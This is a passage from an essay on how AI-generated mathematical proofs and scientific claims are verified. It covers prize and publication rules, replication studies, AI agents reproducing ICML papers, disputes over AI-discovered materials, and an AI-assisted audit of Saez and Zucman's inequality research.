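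Under the current rules, that certificate does not shorten the two-year wait. If a journal published the proof this month, Clay could not award the prize before December 2028. The wait would add little evidence that the steps are valid, but mathematicians could use the time to understand the argument and settle who deserves credit. Clay may relax its rules on where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct, so a machine-checked proof might not need to appear in an ordinary journal.

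The rules do not say what happens when a person directed the work and a model supplied key steps. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided, according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. General acceptance has also become harder to interpret. The rules treat it as a sign that experts have examined a proof, but for this proof it could mean only that they trust the checkers. The mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% certain that the proof was correct, though no human fully understood it.

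### Proposals for reform

*Rethinking Publication* (2026) proposes separating two decisions that journals now make together: whether the knowledge is sound, new and important, and who gets credit and accepts responsibility for it. The best argument for separating them is that readers mainly need to know whether they can rely on a result, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A journal could then certify a sound AI-written result without deciding whether a model can be an author.

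However, a paper's origin is also evidence about its reliability. Outside mathematics, referees rely on records that they can't recompute, so it matters whether the proposer has fabricated results before or ran a thousand experiments to get one success. Referees should therefore know how a result was produced, even if they ignore who gets the credit. The proposal also relies on experts to grade whether a paper exceeds what the best AI system available at the time could have produced, but few referees can keep up with what AI systems can do. Running fresh agents on the task, as Ning and colleagues do, would be more reliable than asking experts for their opinion.

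The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, calls on mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, to remain personally responsible for the correctness of their results and to refuse to list AI systems as authors, as The Next Web reports. The case for this is that someone has to answer questions, correct mistakes and lose reputation if the work is careless. A model can't lose reputation, and a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its model.

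The main objection is that someone can take responsibility for a proof without having checked it. Alpöge has said that he was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out. Readers know from his signature whom to ask, but the evidence that the proof is correct comes from Lean. Personal responsibility is more useful for experimental work, where no program can confirm that the data are genuine. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman raises a separate problem about credit. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but not the earlier work behind those results. As AI-written proofs accumulate between a new theorem and older human work, the human authors will no longer be cited, even if everyone follows the rules.

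A third reform would run automatic checks before any person reads the paper. Software would look up the references, rerun the code where possible, check any formal proofs and search for mathematical mistakes. This would save referees from spending time on faults a program can find. Bianchi and colleagues' tool also suggested correct repairs for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified, so authors could fix many of them before submission.

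But these checks create work too. At the measured rates, the tool would raise about one false alarm per NeurIPS paper, or about 24,000 at a conference the size of ICML, and someone would have to check each one. Referees might also review a paper less carefully after seeing that it had passed, and authors could revise a paper until the tool raised no more alarms, even if the paper was still unsound.

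Both problems are manageable if journals use different checks for different purposes. A journal can block a paper until the authors explain a reference that does not exist, or code that gives a different number from the one reported, because anyone can confirm these faults. A language model's opinion of the argument should go to the authors and referees as advice. Journals could try this without settling the dispute over authorship. They could measure whether it works by sending the same papers to two committees and showing the results of the checks to only one.

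## Replication as independent verification

Unlike referees, replicators do some of the work again, and the value of their verdict depends on how much of the original they reuse.

### From the same code to a different method

Outsiders have four ways to check the claim that the new training method lowers error from 20% to 19%. Each option in the table reuses less of the company's work than the one above it.

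| What the outsiders do | Errors they can expose | What they still share with the company |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the company's code on its data | Invented numbers, missing files, a score from a different version of the program | Bugs, data, the choice of test, unequal tuning |
| Write new code for the same data | Bugs, and steps that the paper leaves out | Near-copies of test images, wrong labels, the choice of test |
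| Apply the same method to new data | A lucky result, selective reporting, faults in the original data | Flaws in the method, such as leaving the older method on its default settings |
| Use a different method and new data | Bias built into the original method | Assumptions that the whole field makes |

Outsiders who reuse less of the company's work are less likely to repeat its mistakes, but they will find it harder to explain a different result. If the company's own code and seeds give 19.6% instead of 19%, something is wrong with the files or the report. If a different method shows no improvement on new images, the claim may be false, the new images may be harder, or the outsiders may have made a mistake. Testing on new data can't replace a rerun. A company could invent its numbers for a method that happens to work, and a test on new data would confirm the claim without exposing the fraud.

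One project can combine several of these checks. In 1999, Roger Pielke Jr. and Chris Landsea reported that hurricanes did much more damage in the United States in La Niña years than in El Niño years, based on data from 1925 to 1997. In 2026, Pielke used the coding agent Claude Code to repeat the analysis for those years and extend it to the 28 seasons since. The pattern held in both periods, but only the 28 new seasons could show whether the original pattern was luck. Updated temperature records and thresholds also changed the classification of a few of the original years, leaving 20 El Niño years instead of 22. Pielke was checking his own paper, so the check was not independent of the proposer, even though he used a coding agent.

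Official definitions of these checks conflict. The US National Academies (2019) define *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and *replicability* as getting consistent results across studies that ask the same question, each with its own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, awards a paper a "Results Reproduced" badge if another team obtains its main results partly with the authors' files, and a "Results Replicated" badge if the team obtains them without those files.

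If outsiders write new code and run it on a public benchmark, the paper they are checking can earn the ACM's "replicated" badge. By the National Academies' definition, however, they have not replicated the result, because they collected no data. If they instead run the company's code on newly collected images, they have replicated the result according to the National Academies but only reproduced it according to the ACM. The ACM swapped the two words in 2020, so older computing papers use them the other way round. Because neither word is enough, a certificate should list what the checkers reused.

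### How often people can repeat published results

The best recent figures for human replicators come from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It started in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers (Zimmer, The New York Times, 2026).

For the programme's test of reproducibility, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers from 62 journals. According to *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, only 144 of the papers came with data that outsiders could use. The team rebuilt the datasets of 38 others from their sources and assessed 143 papers in all. About 54% gave exactly the published results, and 73.5% came within 15% of them. The team confirmed the results of 105 papers at least approximately, or 17.5% of the sample, and many more papers went unconfirmed because data were missing than because the results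 differed.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 164 papers that had reported a positive result, using data that the original researchers had not used. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication was large enough to detect an effect of the original size 99.6% of the time. For 49.3% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. It found no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant effect in a different direction or pattern for 9.7%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

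An earlier project, which Brian Nosek and colleagues published in 2015, repeated 100 psychology studies. Zimmer gives its success rate as 39%, which is the share that the replicators themselves judged successful. Other measures give quite different rates for both projects:

| What counts as success | Psychology, 2015 | SCORE, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the same direction | 36% | 49.3% |
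| The original effect lies inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 47% | 28.6% |
| The original and new data together show a significant effect | 68% | 74.8% |

SCORE looks more successful than the psychology project by the measure in the first row and less successful by the measure in the second. This is probably because a larger study has a narrower confidence interval, which can exclude an exaggerated original estimate that a smaller study's interval would include. The measure in the third row is generous because it counts the original result as part of the evidence for itself. The SCORE team tried 13 measures, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. A certification rule for replications therefore has to specify its measure in advance.

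These rates do not describe all of social science, because the teams replicated only positive results, and only where they had the resources and expertise. Results were similar in the cancer biology project that Zimmer describes, where fewer than half of 50 experiments held up.

### Why a failed replication does not refute a claim

A study that can easily detect an effect of the published size may miss a smaller one. With about 330 people, a study has a 99.6% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, the median in SCORE's replications, the same study has about a 44% chance of detecting it.

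A failed replication is strong evidence against the published effect but weak evidence against a smaller one. It divides the odds of a correlation of 0.25, relative to no effect, by about 240, but those of a correlation of 0.10 by less than two. Published effects also tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results and chance overestimates are more likely to be significant. Replications should therefore find somewhat smaller effects even if every original claim was true.

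The replication may also have tested a different claim from the original study. The SCORE team asks how someone today should repeat a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as its example. A replicator could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues made a similar objection to the psychology project in 2016. For one study, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the project's replicators asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

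These objections are reasonable, but relying on them narrows the original claim. If an effect appears only with Israelis and military service, a paper that claimed it for people in general claimed too much. If an author attributes every failed replication to another difference, the claim ends up applying only to the original experiment. The fairest way to use these objections is to state before the replication which differences would matter, as the advance reviews in SCORE encouraged people to do.

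### AI agents as replicators

Few people replicate published work, because it takes a lot of time and earns little credit. AI agents could greatly reduce the work involved. In July 2026, SAI Labs, whose co-founders include Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, released the results of a test on all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for oral presentation that year. Its agents extracted the main claims from each paper, downloaded the code and data, reran the experiments where they could, and compared the results.

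Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of these papers, and more than 80% of the claims in eight. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) says that over 40% of the claims passed in the 34 papers, and counts them among 105 completed reproductions. Two claims out of five is 40%, so both articles probably describe the same threshold.

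Some of the faults are clearly in the papers. One paper reported training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judge model, but the released code contained neither the judge nor any program that could produce the table. Four papers relied on models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

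But the low success rate does not mean that most claims were false. Huxiu reports a median score of 28% to 30% of a paper's claims, which rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI left out experiments that the agents had not started, had abandoned early or could not fit on their hardware. Cost partly explains the low scores. SAI estimated that a full rerun would cost about $8,900 for the median paper, more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

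Neither account separates the remaining failures caused by the papers from those caused by the agents, and other tests suggest that the agents could have caused a large share. In O'Connell's *ClaroAI-Bench*, an agent with only basic tools, unlike a fully equipped one, failed to reproduce the results of any of 35 biomedical papers. K-Dense, a company that promotes AI for science, cites a 2026 study by Alizadeh and colleagues in which Claude Code reproduced 78% of the papers, while earlier agents had rarely passed 35–40% on comparable work.

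Suppose agents reproduce 29% of a set of claims and never wrongly report a success. If they succeed on 78% of the claims that a perfect replicator could reproduce, then about 37% of the set is reproducible. If they succeed on only 40% of those claims, then about 73% of the set is reproducible. The same result could mean that most of the claims fail or that most hold. SAI could narrow the range by giving its agents papers that people have already reproduced and counting how many the agents fail to reproduce.

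A larger effort has measured how often replicators disagree. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited anyone to use a coding agent to try to reproduce a paper from the conference and publish a log for an automated judge to check. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

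For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results. In each case, at least one team made a mistake or tested something different from the others. Limited computing power probably contributed, because Hugging Face offered participants only $20 of processor credit each. Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence than the number of logs suggests, because many participants probably used the same few models, which tend to make the same errors.

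AI agents are getting better at rerunning scientific code. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues report that scores have reached the ceiling on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark for this task, but warn that high accuracy can hide shortcuts. Judging what a rerun means is a separate skill. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams in assessing research*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) found that AI-assisted teams assessed the reproducibility of social science better than AI-led teams, but no better than teams without AI.

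### Separate programs for the same idea

Two competent replicators can disagree without either making a mistake, because a paper's description leaves choices open. In *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible* (2023), researchers rewrote the entries to an image-analysis competition from their written descriptions and had to guess many missing details. Most entries moved by about one place in the ranking, but the winner changed.

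*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines the same problem in automated research, where an agent tries several ideas and continues with the one that scores best. The team, which includes the developers of the Discovery Certification Protocol, wrote down four ideas for improving a standard prediction program, such as stopping its training early or filtering its inputs. AI agents then wrote many separate programs for each idea. The whole project involved 3,048 attempts on 31 prediction tasks.

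In a typical case, twelve programs for one idea scored between 86.25% and 87.5%. The test had only 160 examples, so the best and worst programs differed by two correct answers.

On 18 of the tasks, the researchers had five programs written for each idea, chose the idea with the best average and kept its best program. They then compared that program with twelve new ones written from the same description. They did this for a restricted agent, which could call its model only four times, and for one that could read and edit files more freely:

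| | Restricted agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of the selected program over the baseline | 0.48 points | 0.80 points |
| Average gain of new programs for the same idea | 0.10 points | 0.35 points |
| Difference | 0.38 points | 0.45 points |

More than half of each gain therefore came from the selected program rather than the idea. However, a few tasks accounted for most of the difference, which was only about 0.03 points on the median task.

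The choice of program also affected which idea came out ahead. The researchers split the twelve new programs into two halves and used one half to choose an idea. A different idea came out ahead in the other half 17% of the time for the restricted agent and 12% of the time for the freer one, partly because of ties. The study's main tests found no clear evidence that averaging several programs leads to a better choice of idea than relying on one.

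Other evidence suggests that the problem is usually small. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), two models, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.1, each implemented the same 66 ideas. For 58 of the ideas, the two scores differed by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the exceptions were open-ended ideas that left choices to the model, such as which extra data to use. In others, an implementation failed, for example because a model set its own time limit and stopped before training had finished.

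These results affect what a certificate covers. If the company sells a program, rerunning it is the right test. If the company claims that the idea behind the program works, outsiders should write several new programs from the description, and a single failure among them is only weak evidence against the idea.

In an experiment called #fincap, 164 teams of people separately estimated six trends from the same financial data. In *AI "Errors"*, Menkveld (2026) describes a follow-up that gives AI systems the same instructions and calls any difference between the spread of their answers and the spread of the human answers an "AI error". Menkveld concedes that treating people as the gold standard is debatable. If the human teams disagree among themselves, a difference between a single AI analysis and a single human one does not show which is wrong.

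### Laboratory results and their interpretation

Physical measurements can help verify an AI system's claims independently, because the system's confidence in a compound has no effect on how the compound scatters X-rays. But someone still has to interpret the measurements, and that interpretation can depend on the claim being tested.

At A-Lab, in Berkeley, California, robots mixed and heated powders to make compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. An instrument then measured how each powder scattered X-rays, and software used the pattern to identify the compound. In 2023, the team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials in 17 days of continuous operation.

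In 2024, a group of chemists that included Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main criticisms were that the software's automatic fits to the patterns were unreliable and that the predictions ignored *disorder*. A predicted crystal might have two metals in separate, fixed positions, while in the real powder the two metals share the same positions at random. Chemists already knew many of the disordered compounds. Ordered and disordered versions can produce similar X-ray patterns, so software that looks only for the ordered version may report a known compound as a new one.

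The critics reinterpreted the patterns that A-Lab had published, so they did not need to make any materials themselves. Repeating the experiment would have been less useful, because a second laboratory with the same recipes, instrument and software would probably have made the same powders and misidentified them in the same way. The correction that followed left only the narrower claim about target compounds that Li describes.

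Google DeepMind's predicted crystals led to a similar dispute, but most of the evidence came from a model instead of a measurement. According to La Opinión's *La disputa entre matemáticos que aviva el temor de que la IA*, the company announced more than two million new crystal structures and considered about 380,000 of them promising enough to make. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, examined a random sample. They found no truly novel compound in it and argued that many of the structures were simple adaptations of known materials. They said that chemists needed to check the method's output much more thoroughly, though they did not call the method itself wrong.

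DeepMind replied that it had checked every structure for novelty. It also argued that a material should not be dismissed just because it looks familiar, since swapping a single atom has produced many useful materials, from phone components to sunscreens.

Both sides have a point, because they mean different things by "new". A structure can be missing from every database and still be one that any chemist could have written down by swapping an element in a known crystal. More laboratory work would show which predicted crystals chemists can make, but not which meaning of "new" is right. A certification rule would have to define novelty first. Checking a random sample, as the critics did, is a good way to apply that definition, since nobody can examine 380,000 structures by hand.

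Agreement between published measurements can be misleading if they share a source. Qazinform reports that Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, noticed that his AI model's predicted boiling points disagreed with a standard reference database. He checked the original papers and found that the database was wrong. Some inaccurate values came from century-old studies that modern reference works had copied, so a chemist who compared two of those works could have mistaken one old measurement for two independent ones.

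Ratings of Kosmos, an AI system that analyses datasets, reads papers and writes reports, suggest that interpretation is also where AI systems make the most mistakes. In 2025, its developers asked independent scientists to check 102 statements from its reports:

| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Report of what the literature contains | 82.1% |
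| Interpretation that combines results | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The figure for interpretations comes from only 19 statements, so the long-run rate could be from about 34% to 80%. Still, the overall rate of 79.4% would mislead a reader who cares mainly about a report's conclusions, because conclusions are usually interpretations. Rerunning every analysis in a Kosmos report would check the part that was already the most reliable.

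### The AI audit of Saez and Zucman's papers

Replicators who report errors are making scientific claims too. In a dispute over two economists' work in autumn 2026, outsiders could not check such claims.

Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have published influential estimates of the growing share of income and wealth held by the richest Americans, and they support taxing large fortunes. Six days before Californians voted on a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an AI-assisted audit of 138 of their papers. Pielke reports that the audit listed 147 serious problems, 53 of them "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices". The anonymous auditor or auditors published the findings online but did not release the code or data behind them.

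In the audit's favour, it separated defects from choices that experts could dispute, and it did not claim to have overturned the economists' work. It concluded that the direction of the main results generally held up, but the size of the headline figures often did not. Readers can check a criticism of a published formula against the paper itself, regardless of who wrote the criticism or why.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job". According to El Espectador's *Proposición 40*, an opinion column, he replied that many of the supposed errors were choices of method, that other economists had already discussed the papers, and that later research had improved them. The audit's count partly supports him, since 64% of the serious problems it lists are contested choices. Jason Furman of Harvard used AI to examine the audit and found it biased. Voters rejected the tax, with 53% against.

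The missing records matter more than the politically convenient timing, which does not make the finding false. Without the code and data, readers cannot recompute the corrected estimate of inequality. They also can't judge whether the auditors were independent, because nobody knows who they are. Accounts differ on basic facts too. El Espectador writes that Cowen said he had himself asked an AI to evaluate the work, and that it had found more than 2,000 errors, over 150 of them serious.

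Two thousand errors in 138 papers would be about 14 per paper, but this number means little without a comparison. The auditors could have run the same procedure on papers by economists who reached the opposite conclusions about inequality. If those papers had as many flagged errors, the total would reflect the procedure or the field more than Saez and Zucman. They could also have measured the false alarm rate by having people check a random sample of the flags.

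There was already reason to doubt that an AI system could do this work without close supervision. *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), a post on Cowen's own blog, Marginal Revolution, quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda on an experiment in which he asked several models to check four economic theory papers that each contained a known error. No model located a true error without substantial guidance from him, although he thinks a competent person working with a leading model can do better than current peer review. The sample was small, and finding a flaw in a theoretical argument is different from finding one in an estimate of wealth.

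Pielke, who takes no side on the economists' results, expects AI to produce a wave of replications that contain both real errors and false accusations. He argues that replications "must also be replicable". An ordinary journal comment comes closer to this standard. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, an economist describes finding two major and eight relatively minor problems in a 2021 paper that claimed inventors produce more patents in larger technology clusters. He submitted the criticism under his own name to the *American Economic Review*, which accepted it as a comment. Anyone who disagrees with one of the ten points knows what to dispute and whom to ask.
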